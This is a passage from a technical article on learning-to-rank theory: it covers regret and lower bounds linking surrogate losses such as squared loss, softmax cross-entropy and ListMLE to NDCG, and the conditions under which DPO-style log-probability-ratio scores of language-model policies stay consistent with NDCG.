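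For squared loss on normalised gains, the surrogate regret is exactly $\|g - s\|^2$. The NDCG regret is therefore at most 0.826 times the square root of the surrogate regret. To guarantee an NDCG regret below 0.01, the surrogate regret must be below about 0.00015.

If the labels are deterministic, the best NDCG is 1, so the regret bound becomes a bound on $1 - \mathrm{NDCG}$. Chen, Liu and colleagues restate Cossock and Zhang's result in this form in *Ranking Measures and Loss Functions in Learning to Rank*, but they use labels instead of gains as the targets in the squared loss. That version is false for exponential gains. For example, if two items have labels 4 and 0 and both have scores close to 2, it bounds $1 - \mathrm{NDCG}$ by about 0.32, but ranking them in the wrong order gives 0.37.

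### Shifts, and a bound for cross-entropy

Adding 100 to every score makes the squared error enormous and leaves the ranking as it was. The bound can ignore such a shift. Every ranking hands out the same discounts, so the entries of $d_{\sigma^*} - d_\sigma$ sum to zero, and a constant added to all scores has no effect on the inner product. The error can therefore be measured after the best shift:

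$$\text{NDCG regret} \le \|d_{\sigma^*} - d_\sigma\| \; \min_{b} \|g - s - b\mathbf{1}\|.$$

Only errors in the differences between scores matter. Cossock and Zhang also propose a regression that fits a separate shift $b$ for each list during training.

In fact one may replace the scores by any others that sort the items in the same way, and this yields a bound for the repaired cross-entropy. Let $\Gamma = \sum_j g_j$ and $q_i = g_i / \Gamma$. The surrogate regret $R$ of this loss is $\Gamma$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the softmax probabilities $P(s)$ from $q$. The values $\Gamma P_i(s)$ sort the items as $s$ does, so they can take the place of the scores, and the error becomes $\Gamma \|q - P(s)\|$. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared distance between two probability vectors is at most their divergence. (The usual form uses the sum of absolute differences, which is at least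 $\sqrt{2}$ times the Euclidean distance here because the differences sum to zero.) Hence

$$\text{NDCG regret} \le \|d_{\sigma^*} - d_\sigma\| \sqrt{\Gamma R}.$$

For four items, $\Gamma$ is at most 1.56, so the NDCG regret is at most $1.03\sqrt{R}$. *Calibration and Regret Bounds for Order-Preserving Surrogate Losses in Learning to Rank* (Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, 2013) derives bounds for other widely used order-preserving losses and several DCG-like metrics.

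### Why the square root, and what low noise changes

An example with two items shows where the square root comes from. If their expected normalised gains differ by $\Delta$, putting them in the wrong order lowers expected NDCG by $0.369\,\Delta$. The smallest increase in squared loss that can produce the wrong order is $\Delta^2/2$, which results from moving both scores to the midpoint. The ratio of NDCG regret to surrogate regret is then $0.74/\Delta$, which grows without limit as $\Delta$ shrinks. A model's small surrogate regret can therefore come entirely from near-ties, where each unit of it lowers NDCG the most.

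If every query had a gap of at least 0.2, the ratio could not exceed 3.7, and NDCG regret would fall in proportion to surrogate regret. This is the idea behind a low-noise condition. In 2011, Ravikumar and colleagues gave a general conversion from surrogate regret to NDCG regret and an improved one under a "low noise" or "large margin" condition.

*A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* derives the rates in a more general setting. There, Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi define the margin of a query as the gap in expected performance between the best output and the next best. The noise condition with exponent $p$ requires the share of queries with a margin below $\varepsilon$ to shrink faster than $\varepsilon^p$. For NDCG and surrogates with a strongly convex potential, the result is

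$$\text{NDCG regret} \le \text{constant} \times (\text{surrogate regret})^{(p+1)/(p+2)}.$$

The exponent is 1/2 with no assumption ($p = 0$), 2/3 for $p = 1$ and 3/4 for $p = 2$, and it approaches 1 as near-ties become rarer. If all margins exceed some fixed $\delta$, a small enough surrogate regret on every query makes the NDCG regret zero. The same paper proves that, without an assumption about the margins, the worst-case exponent can't exceed 1/2 for surrogates in its class with a twice-differentiable potential.

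Nowak-Vila and colleagues get a surrogate regret of order $n^{-1/2}$ after $n$ examples for averaged stochastic gradient descent, when the best scoring function is in the class the learner searches. Taking the square root gives a bound of order $n^{-1/4}$ on the regret in the target metric, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many examples.

The low-noise assumption has two problems in ranking. If the margin counts every other ranking, it is zero whenever two items have the same expected normalised gain, although their order doesn't matter. Counting only rankings that are strictly worse than the best fixes this. The more serious problem is that the margin of a long list is tiny almost regardless of its labels. The discounts at ranks 100 and 101 differ by only 0.0003, so swapping the items at those ranks barely changes NDCG, even if one is much better than the other. A cut-off helps,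 because NDCG@k ignores the order below rank $k$.

### Errors far down the list

For NDCG@10 and a list of at least 20 items, the largest distance between two discount vectors is 2.23, however long the list. Cossock and Zhang's constant is exact in this case because a bad ranking can fill the top ten with items that the best ranking leaves out. But the error $\|g - s\|$ still accumulates over every item. If each of 1,000 scores is off by 0.05, the error is 1.58. For NDCG@3, the constant is 1.82 and the bound is therefore 2.87, which is uninformative because NDCG never exceeds 1.

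A second theorem by Cossock and Zhang addresses this. Its bound counts both overestimates and underestimates for a chosen set of items that includes the true top $k$. For all other items, it counts only the largest overestimate, after subtracting from each overestimate a fraction $\gamma$ of that item's distance to the $k$-th best item. This subtraction increases the constant in the bound by the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

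In the example, suppose every item outside the top three lies at least 0.1 below the third. With $\gamma = 1/2$, overestimating those items by 0.05 adds nothing to the bound. Only the top three items contribute, with a combined error of 0.087, and the bound falls from 2.87 to 0.31. This is still loose, but it no longer depends on the length of the list.

They concluded that regression should estimate the scores of the best items accurately and only needs to keep the other items' scores from being too high. They turned this into a weighted squared loss and report that Yahoo used a variant to optimise its production search engine.

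### A lower bound from cross-entropy

A lower bound on NDCG can be computed from the surrogate loss alone, whereas a regret bound also requires the lowest achievable loss, which is usually unknown when labels are noisy. In *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, Bruch, Wang and colleagues (2019) proved such lower bounds with binary labels for NDCG and for mean reciprocal rank, which averages one over the rank of the first relevant item. Bruch extended the NDCG result to graded labels in 2021. The simplest version uses each item's gain divided by the total gain as its target, $\phi_i = G(r_i)/\sum_j G(r_j)$.

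1. An item's rank is one plus the number of items that score higher. Each of those contributes 1 to the rank, and $e^{s_j - s_i}$ is more than 1 when $s_j > s_i$ and positive otherwise, so

$$\sigma(i) \le 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{s_j - s_i} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}}{e^{s_i}} = \frac{1}{P_i(s)}.$$

   One over the rank is therefore at least the item's softmax probability.

2. For every whole number $k \ge 1$, $1 + k \le 2^k$, so $\log_2(1+k) \le k$ and the discount $d(k)$ is at least $1/k$. With the first step, this gives $\mathrm{DCG} \ge \sum_i G(r_i)\, P_i(s)$.

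3. No discount exceeds 1, so the ideal DCG is at most the sum of the gains. Dividing gives $\mathrm{NDCG} \ge \sum_i \phi_i P_i(s)$.

4. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Applying this to the average over lists and to the average over items with weights $\phi_i$ gives

$$\log\big(\text{mean NDCG}\big) \ge \text{mean of } \sum_i \phi_i \log P_i(s) = -L,$$

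   where $L$ is the mean cross-entropy. So the mean NDCG is at least $e^{-L}$.

Bruch's theorem covers all targets of the form $2^{r_i} - \gamma_i$, with each $\gamma_i$ between 0 and 1. It bounds the mean of a translated NDCG, $\text{NDCG} + 1/\text{DCG}_{\text{ideal}}$, where the added term makes up for targets that exceed the gains. When every $\gamma_i$ is 1, the targets equal the gains and the proof works without the added term.

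The 2019 paper used each label divided by the sum of the labels as the target, and it notes that its bound fails for graded labels. Making the targets match the gains extends the bound to graded labels.

Both the loss and the NDCG in this bound are averages over the same lists. To bound the NDCG on new lists, we need the training loss to be close to the expected loss. Bruch shows that changing every score by at most $\epsilon$ changes the cross-entropy by at most $2\epsilon$, regardless of list length, so his generalisation bound doesn't get worse for longer lists.

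### How tight is it?

When exactly one of four items is relevant, the ideal DCG is 1, the cross-entropy is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the relevant item's softmax probability, and the bound is $\mathrm{NDCG} \ge P$. The possible values of NDCG are 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431, and a random order averages 0.640. Since NDCG is always at least 0.431, the bound is uninformative unless $P$ exceeds 0.431. But when $P$ exceeds 0.5, no other item can have a higher probability, so the relevant item is ranked first and NDCG is 1.

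| Softmax probability $P$ | Guaranteed by the bound | Lowest NDCG that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | at most 0.25 | 0.431 |
| 0.25 to 0.33 | at most 0.33 | 0.500 |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | at most 0.5 | 0.631 |
| above 0.5 | between 0.5 and 1 | 1 |

Much of the slack comes from the second step, which replaces the logarithmic discount with the much steeper $1/k$. Without this step, the bound is $\mathrm{NDCG} \ge 1/\log_2(1 + 1/P)$, which is 0.47 at $P = 0.3$ instead of 0.3.

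The bound is more informative for longer lists. With one relevant item among 1,000, the worst NDCG is 0.10 and a random order averages 0.12, so a softmax probability of 0.3 on the relevant item guarantees a better NDCG than random ordering gives on average.

The bound is weaker when several items are relevant, because the loss can no longer reach zero. With $n$ equally relevant items, the lowest possible cross-entropy is $\log n$, so the bound never guarantees an NDCG above $1/n$, even for a perfect ranking. For the labels 3, 2, 1 and 0, the lowest cross-entropy is 0.86, so the bound guarantees an NDCG of 0.42 at best, which is less than the 0.55 that the worst order of those items achieves.

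Subtracting the lowest possible loss before taking the exponential does not fix this, because the resulting inequality is false. For two items with gains 7 and 3 and almost equal scores in the wrong order, the inequality implies an NDCG of at least 0.92, but the actual value is 0.83.

The bound guarantees almost nothing when a query has more than a few relevant pages, which casts doubt on using it to explain a result from Bruch and colleagues. They compared ListNet with LambdaMART, a boosted-tree method whose gradients depend on how much swapping each pair of documents would change NDCG. On the web-search dataset Web30K, LambdaMART's lead in NDCG@5 was 5.3% with graded labels and 3.1% after they made the labels binary. On a Yahoo dataset, the lead shrank from 1.7% to 0.7%. They read this as agreement with their analysis, since the bound covers only binary labels. A likelier reason for the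 smaller lead is that making the labels binary makes ListNet's targets proportional to the gains, which they are not for graded labels.

Chen and colleagues prove a similar bound for ListMLE. They treat ranking as a series of choices, in which the model has to pick the best remaining item at each step. A wrong choice means that the right item had a probability below 1/2, which adds more than $\log 2$ to the loss. If $G_{\max}$ is the gain of the highest grade on the scale, they obtain

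$$1 - \mathrm{NDCG} \le \frac{G_{\max}}{N(r) \log 2} \times \text{ListMLE loss}.$$

For the labels 3, 2, 1 and 0, this bound exceeds the NDCG of the worst order only when the loss is below 0.42. But a loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ already rules out a wrong choice at any step, so NDCG is already 1 wherever the bound is informative. Weighting each step by its gain times its discount tightens the bound. On OHSUMED, a medical search benchmark, this weighting raised ListMLE's NDCG@5 from 0.447 to 0.459.

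### Tighter bounds

Recommender-system researchers have tried to close the gap by changing the loss. The first step of the proof works with any nonnegative function that is at least 1 when another item scores higher, and the exponential is only one such function. *PSL* (2024) replaces it with functions closer to the step from 0 to 1 and proves that, for binary labels, the negative logarithm of DCG is at most the new loss, which is at most the softmax loss.

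*Large-scale Stochastic Optimization of NDCG Surrogates for Deep Learning with Provable Convergence* derives a lower bound on NDCG itself rather than on its logarithm. It overestimates each item's rank with a squared hinge function and substitutes this estimate into the NDCG formula. With a single relevant item and a margin of 1, the bound reaches 1 once that item's score is at least 1 higher than every other score, whereas the softmax bound approaches 1 only as the lead goes to infinity.

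These results don't automatically extend to NDCG with a cut-off. A relevant item at rank 2 can have a softmax probability of 0.3 while NDCG@1 is 0, so the softmax bound is false for NDCG@1. *Breaking the Top-K Barrier* (2025) names the gap between NDCG and NDCG@K as the main limitation of softmax loss.

### A bound is not consistency

A bound does not make a loss consistent with NDCG, although the same paper also says that the softmax bound ensures this. Consistency depends on where the loss has its minimum, which a bound does not determine. In Bruch's counterexample, a loss that always equals 2 is an upper bound on the NDCG error, but every model minimises it equally well. ListMLE also has a bound and is inconsistent.

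The ambiguous query at $p = 0.35$ shows how this happens with cross-entropy. When the targets are the gains divided by their sum, the lowest expected loss is 1.0980. The scores that achieve it rank item 1 first, and the bound guarantees an expected NDCG of at least 0.3335. Scores that rank item 1 last can't reduce the loss below 1.0986, where the bound guarantees at least 0.3333. Minimising the loss therefore raises the guarantee by 0.0002 but lowers the actual expected NDCG from 0.825 to 0.801.

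Cross-entropy is consistent in special cases, such as one relevant item per list, but this follows from where its minimum lies, not from the bound. In their 2025 paper, Pu and colleagues distinguish consistency from having such a bound and call consistency more fundamental.

### High scores on long lists

A guaranteed NDCG of 0.9 is strong only if a bad ranking would score much lower, and on long lists a bad ranking can score very high. Wang and colleagues proved that NDCG tends to 1 for every ranking function as the list grows. This happens because the logarithm in the discount grows so slowly. In a list of a million items, the discount is 0.053 at the halfway point and 0.050 at the end. Almost all items have ranks with nearly the same weight, so reordering them changes NDCG little.

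The convergence is slow too. If exactly half of the items are relevant, the formula for NDCG gives these values:

| Items | Random order, on average | Worst order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

On the longest of these lists, an NDCG of 0.9 is worse than random. Regret is also harder to interpret there, because a regret of 0.05 is almost half the difference in NDCG between the worst order and the best.

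The theorem assumes that the share of relevant items stays fixed as the list grows. When a large catalogue has only a handful of relevant items, random rankings score low instead, averaging 0.12 for one relevant item among 1,000. Interpreting a score therefore requires a random baseline computed from the same labels. Without one, a score can mislead even for a list of four items. The ranking B, A, D, C from the first worked example scores 0.84, but random rankings of the same items average 0.75, so it covers only about a third of the distance from random to perfect.

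The discount causes this compression. Wang and colleagues show that with binary labels and the discount $k^{-\beta}$, for $\beta$ between 0 and 1, NDCG tends to a limit that differs between ranking functions. Their formula gives a limit of $\rho^{\beta}$ for a random order, where $\rho$ is the share of relevant items. With half the items relevant and $\beta = 1/2$, that is 0.71, while a perfect order scores 1. A cut-off has a similar effect. On a long list with half the items relevant, a random order has an average NDCG@10 of 0.5, and this average stays the same as the list grows.

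## Can policy log-probability ratios reach the scores that a consistent loss asks for?

The log-probability ratios of a sufficiently flexible policy can match any bounded score function, up to a constant shared by all responses to a prompt. Losses that don't depend on this constant, including cross-entropy, therefore stay consistent with NDCG. Squared loss does depend on it and can lead to the wrong order if the training responses don't come from the reference policy. Real language models have shared parameters and are less flexible, so consistency guarantees much less for them.

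### The normalisation constraint

Solving the definition of the log-ratio score for the policy gives $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$. These probabilities must sum to one over all possible responses, so

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = 1.$$

In words, the reference-weighted average of $e^{s/\beta}$ is 1.

No probability exceeds 1, so a response's score is at most $\beta \log (1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response with reference probability 0.5 cannot score above 0.07. By Jensen's inequality, the average score under the reference policy is at most zero, so if some responses score above zero, others must score below it. Scores have no lower limit, because a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

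### Losses that ignore a shared constant

Let $f(x, y)$ be any bounded function. Using it as the reward in the identity behind DPO gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{f/\beta}$. This policy's log-ratio score differs from $f$ only by a constant for each prompt, so both rank the responses to a prompt the same way.

A shift-invariant loss has the same value for $f$ and for this score. For a prompt with a fixed list of responses, policies can therefore reach every value of the expected loss that free scores can reach, and with the same ranking. The lowest approachable loss is the same too, and so is every regret. Consistency and the regret bounds carry over unchanged. (A per-response score faces a further difficulty when the other responses in the list vary, which the next section takes up.)

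ListMLE, ApproxNDCG and cross-entropy on normalised gains are all shift-invariant. NeuralNDCG is too, unless the scores first pass through a tanh. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) rely on the same property in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. They train a policy on rankings of its own responses, and note that adding a per-prompt constant to the implied reward changes neither the optimal policy nor the ranking probabilities.

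Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and exactly one is good. A is the good one with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so their expected normalised gains are 0.6 and 0.4. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and $\beta = 0.1$. Cross-entropy is minimised by a score difference of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. A's score can't exceed 0.022, so almost the whole difference has to come from lowering B's score. The policy that achieves it has scores of 0.022 and −0.384, and gives A 99.6% of the time.

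### Squared loss on normalised gains

Squared loss fits the log-probability ratios to specific targets, the normalised gains, which are never negative. To meet a target of 0, the policy must keep a response at its reference probability, and to meet a positive target it must raise the response above that probability. If every response has a target and at least one target is positive, the policy can't meet them all, because its probabilities would sum to more than 1.

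To find the compromise, write $t(y)$ for the expected normalised gain of response $y$, treated here as fixed, and $p(y)$ for the distribution that supplies the training responses. The task is to minimise

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\big(s(y) - t(y)\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta} = 1.$$

Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $s(y)$ to zero gives

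$$2p(y)\big(s(y) - t(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta} = 0.$$

With $c = \lambda/(2\beta)$, this becomes

$$s(y) + c\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{p(y)}\, e^{s(y)/\beta} = t(y).$$

The constant $c$ is positive, which we can show by relaxing the constraint so that the weighted average is at most 1 instead of exactly 1. The relaxed problem is convex, and the average at its solution is still exactly 1 because the targets themselves would give an average above 1. The solution therefore also solves the original problem, and every score is below its target.

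If the responses come from the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/p$ is 1 everywhere and the condition reads $s + c\,e^{s/\beta} = t$. The left side increases with $s$, so a higher target always gets a higher score. **Squared loss then distorts the spacing of the scores but keeps their order.**

With any other source, the size of the reduction depends on the response. Raising a score uses up probability in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but missing a target costs loss in proportion to $p$. The cheapest responses to sacrifice are those that the reference policy gives often and the training data contain rarely. A response $i$ with a higher target than $j$ ends up below it when

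$$c\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)}{p(i)} - \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)}{p(j)}\right) e^{s(j)/\beta} > t(i) - t(j).$$

This can't happen if the better response always has the smaller ratio. It therefore can't happen with data from a stronger model, which over-represent good responses relative to the reference policy.

In the two-response example, suppose the training data reverse the reference proportions and contain A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. Squared loss then puts B above A:

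| Squared loss, $\beta = 0.1$ | Score of A | Score of B | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses from the reference policy | 0.006 | −0.027 | yes |
| Reversed proportions | −0.077 | 0.114 | no |
| Reversed proportions, targets centred on 0.5 | 0.015 | −0.102 | yes |
| Reversed proportions, offset fitted | 0.019 | −0.181 | yes |

Sampling from the policy being trained is also safe. When $p$ equals the current policy, the factor $(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/p)\,e^{s/\beta}$ is 1, so the condition becomes $s = t - c$, and the scores have the right order and spacing. This assumes that $p$ is held fixed when taking the gradient.

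The constraint often has no effect on a fixed dataset. If the data contain a few responses per prompt, a flexible policy can take the extra probability they need from all other responses, which have no targets. With $\beta = 0.1$, even a target of 1 requires multiplying a response's probability by only $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A 200-token response whose tokens have an average probability of 0.6 has a total probability of about $10^{-44}$, so four such responses can all meet their targets. The constraint matters when new responses keep arriving and the data cover most of what the reference policy produces.

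### Centring the targets or fitting an offset

Subtracting $\beta \log Z$ from the targets removes the conflict, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{t/\beta}$ under the reference policy. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use squared loss on log-ratio scores with this offset. They explain that $Z$ is hard to estimate because rare responses with high rewards dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, they calculate that a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples.

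The problem is milder with normalised gains, because they never exceed 1. If one reference response in 1,000 has a target of 1 and the rest have targets of 0, then $Z$ is about 23, and the rare response accounts for 96% of $Z$. A few hundred samples would probably not include that response.

Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating $Z$ by replacing the reward with its quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher. Quantiles of a continuous reward are uniformly distributed, so $Z$ is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the offset $\beta \log Z$ is 0.77, so only responses in roughly the top 23% gain probability.

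This works when each response has one fixed reward. With noisy labels, taking quantiles before averaging can reverse the NDCG order. Suppose 50%, 70% and 95% of reference responses have normalised gains of at most 0, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. A response that always gets 0.5 has an average quantile of 0.70. One that gets 0 or 0.9 with equal probability has a lower average gain, 0.45, but a higher average quantile, 0.725. To preserve the order, the quantiles would have to be computed from the expected gains, which are unknown.

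A simpler choice is to subtract the reference policy's average target. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at most $\beta \log Z$, so $c$ stays non-negative, and the order is preserved if the responses come from the reference policy. Subtracting too much is riskier because it makes all the targets too low. The policy's probabilities must still sum to one, and putting the leftover probability on a rare response may increase the loss least.

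The generalised divergence has this problem even without centring, because its target scores are $s = \log g$, which are never positive. Suppose two responses have reference probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 and expected normalised gains of 0.55 and 0.45, with data sampled from the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$. The loss is then smallest at scores of about −0.60 and 0.46, which rank the responses in the wrong order. At $\beta = 1$ with the same data source, the constraint holds the exponential term constant, and the loss reduces to cross-entropy.

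Fitting the offset for each list, as in Cossock and Zhang's regression, avoids having to choose it. The best offset is the average gap between scores and targets, and substituting it gives

$$\min_b \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(s_i - t_i - b\big)^2 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i<j} \Big((s_i - s_j) - (t_i - t_j)\Big)^2.$$

This loss is shift-invariant, and its expected value is smallest when $s$ equals $g$ plus any constant, so it is consistent with NDCG under log-ratio scores. It needs no estimate of $Z$ and no extra parameters. For two responses, it has the form of REBEL, which fits differences in log-ratios to differences in reward. Matrenok and colleagues object that such losses discard absolute information, such as the fact that both responses in a pair are bad. That information may matter for the quality of the policy, but NDCG depends only on the order of the responses.

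### When a target is zero

Cross-entropy has a different problem with log-ratio scores. The best score for a response that always has label 0 is minus infinity, so training drives the response's probability under the policy towards zero. In web search, a score of minus infinity only places a document last, but a language model would never generate a response with that score.

Bruch's targets avoid this because he draws a new $\gamma_i$ for each numerator $2^{r_i} - \gamma_i$ in every training iteration, uniformly between 0 and 1. A response with label 0 then has an average numerator of 1/2. But the divisor still isn't the ideal DCG. In the ambiguous query, fixing every $\gamma_i$ at 1/2 moves the threshold for putting item 1 first from 0.333 to 0.417, past the correct value of 0.380.

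Dividing the same numerators by the ideal DCG, and using the results as weights without rescaling them, restores consistency. The expected weight of item $i$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2^{r_i} - \gamma_i}{N(r)}\right] = g_i + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N(r)}\right].$$

The added term is the same for every item, so the items stay in the order given by $g$. Adding a small constant directly to every normalised gain has the same effect.

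Positive targets keep the scores finite, but the probabilities can still change by a very large factor. With numerators of 7.5 for label 3 and 0.5 for label 0, the best scores differ by $\log 15 = 2.7$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the corresponding log-probability ratios differ by 27, so the probability ratios differ by a factor of more than $10^{11}$.

Bruch also describes a variant that adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the softmax denominator, which makes the matrix of second derivatives invertible for boosted trees but removes shift-invariance. Gradient descent on a language model doesn't need an invertible matrix, so there is no reason to use this variant there.

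### Models with shared parameters

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, argues that ordinary consistency is not relevant to a learner restricted to a smaller class $\mathcal{H}$ of functions. An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound compares the model with the best function in its own class, and guarantees that if the model's excess surrogate loss is small, its excess target error is also small.

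Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that for preference pairs such a bound can be worthless. They make three assumptions about the class:

- For any pair of responses, some function in the class ranks it correctly.
- The class contains the function that scores everything zero.
- For every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a pair that no function in the class separates by $\varepsilon$ or more.

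They call the last property equicontinuity and intend it to describe near-synonymous responses. Under these assumptions, any bound on ranking error that holds for all data distributions allows an error of 100%, however small the excess surrogate loss.

In the proof, all the data fall on a single pair of responses, and one response is always preferred. The two scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under every function in the class. Some function ranks the pair correctly, so the best ranking error is 0. The zero function ties the two responses, and a tie counts as an error under the paper's convention, so its ranking error is 1. Its loss is $\Phi(0)$, where $\Phi$ is the loss as a function of the score difference, and no function in the class has a loss below $\Phi(\varepsilon)$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the zero function's loss approaches the best in the class, but its ranking error stays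 at 1.

The result doesn't depend on the tie convention, because the class also contains a function that strictly reverses the pair, and its loss is at most $\Phi(-\varepsilon)$. The result also covers NDCG with two items. With one relevant and one irrelevant response, the repaired cross-entropy is the logistic loss of the score difference. If the class can separate the two scores by at most 0.01, a model that ranks the responses wrongly has an excess loss of at most 0.01, but its NDCG is 0.369 below the maximum.

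This doesn't contradict the square-root bounds for free scores. For pairs, Wills and colleagues prove that the shortfall in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess logistic loss. They measure that excess against the lowest loss achievable by any function, which is zero in this example. The nearly tied model has an excess of 0.69, so the bound doesn't restrict its accuracy.

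The negative theorem has little direct bearing on a fixed dataset, because its assumptions conflict there. A dataset contains finitely many pairs, so if the class can rank each pair in either direction, it can also separate each by at least some fixed positive amount, which the equicontinuity condition rules out. A network with unbounded weights violates this condition even more clearly if it can put nearly all its probability on either response, because the score difference then has no upper limit.

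Mohri and Zhong prove a positive result for finite data with deterministic, non-contradictory preferences. If the model can separate every pair and can scale up its logits (the numbers that the softmax turns into token probabilities), then driving the DPO loss to zero drives the ranking error to zero because, as with ListMLE, a single ranking error incurs a loss of at least $\log 2$. But these assumptions also exclude label noise.

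If a limited model can barely separate the items in a pair, ranking them correctly reduces the training loss only slightly, though the pair may still count in full toward NDCG. On the preference dataset UltraFeedback, Mohri and Zhong found that DPO ranked 77% of semantically distinct pairs correctly, but only 59% of the most similar fifth. Annotators probably also disagree more about similar responses, so the model's limits may not explain the whole difference.

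The proposed remedy replaces $\Phi(u)$ with $\Phi(u - \gamma)$, where $u$ is the preferred response's lead and $\gamma$ is a required margin. Scaling the margin to the semantic distance between responses raised accuracy on the most similar pairs to 70%. But the counterexample still applies to the theorem behind this remedy, because the theorem's bound has an extra term for margins that the model can't achieve. If the model can separate a pair by only 0.01 and the margin is 1, this term alone is 0.99 for the logistic loss, so the bound is again almost useless.

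### When the exact minimiser is wrong

In the single-pair example, the best function in the class still ranks the pair correctly, and only near-minimisers rank it incorrectly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that a restricted policy class can make the minimiser itself wrong. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic rule that DPO uses. DPO then finds the reachable scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data.

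Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference policy, and a policy with one parameter $\theta$ whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Up to a constant, the scores are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO fits them by making $\beta\theta$ close to 1. This ranks response 2, the best one, last, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

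The sign of the loss's slope at $\theta = 0$ shows how unbalanced the data must be for DPO to get the order wrong. With equal counts for all three pairs, DPO correctly puts response 2 first. The order goes wrong once the pair of responses 1 and 3 occurs more than 3.65 times as often as each of the other two pairs, assuming those two are equally frequent.

Complete lists with normalised gains would remove this dependence on pair counts, but they don't remove the underlying problem. Suppose three responses have labels 0, 2 and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and the policy can only multiply their probabilities by $e^{\theta a}$, where the feature $a$ is 1, 0.9 and −1.9. The ranking is then 1, 2, 3 if $\theta$ is positive, with an NDCG of 0.659, and 3, 2, 1 if it is negative, with an NDCG of 0.797. The repaired cross-entropy chooses a positive $\theta$, because response 2 has by far the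 largest target and a large feature value. Squared loss with a fitted offset makes the same choice. **Both losses are consistent, and both pick the worse of the two available rankings, even with certain labels.**

In this example, ApproxNDCG is highest on the correct side, approaching 0.797 as $\theta$ falls. But at the usual starting point, $\theta = 0$, its gradient points the other way, towards a local maximum of about 0.75. A surrogate that follows the metric more closely therefore helps a limited model only if the optimiser finds the better region.

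Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to the score of each training response. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They are restricted to directions that, for small policy changes, don't affect which policy in the class best trades reward against divergence from the reference. In the paper's three-response example, AuxDPO gives $\beta\theta = -0.5$ however often each pair occurs, which ranks response 2 first. But because AuxDPO is designed to find that best policy, the log-ratio scores can still be in the wrong order, and in this example response 3 incorrectly stays above response 1.

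A larger model can remove errors that come from a restricted class. Wills and colleagues distinguish these from errors caused by preferences that no score function can represent. Score differences around any cycle of three responses must sum to zero, but the log-odds of real preferences may not, and more capacity doesn't help with that. Normalised gains on a fixed list don't have this problem, because each response has a single expected value $g_i$.

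### Convexity in the parameters

A convex loss in the scores is convex in the parameters if the scores are linear in them, apart from a constant. Log-ratio scores come close to this for log-linear policies, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)}$, where $\psi$ is a fixed vector of features. The score is

$$s_\theta(x, y) = \beta\Big(\theta \cdot \psi(x,y) - \log Z_\theta(x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big).$$

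The term $\log Z_\theta(x)$ is not linear in $\theta$, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in score differences. A shift-invariant loss depends only on those differences, so if it is convex in the scores, it is also convex in $\theta$. Examples are cross-entropy on normalised gains and squared loss with a fitted offset. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove this convexity for the ListMLE loss and for a version that guards against errors in the observed rankings.

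Squared loss without an offset can lose its convexity. For example, with two responses and a uniform reference policy, the data might contain only one of the responses, with a target of 0. The loss is then zero when the policy equals the reference. As the observed response's probability grows towards 1, its score rises towards $\beta \log 2$, and the loss rises and then levels off, which a convex function can't do.

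Convexity also depends on where the lists come from. Wu and colleagues show that when the lists are fixed in advance, a subgradient method gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss after a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. When the current policy generates the lists, $\theta$ also affects which responses appear, and their objective is no longer convex, so they can guarantee only reaching a point where it is nearly flat.

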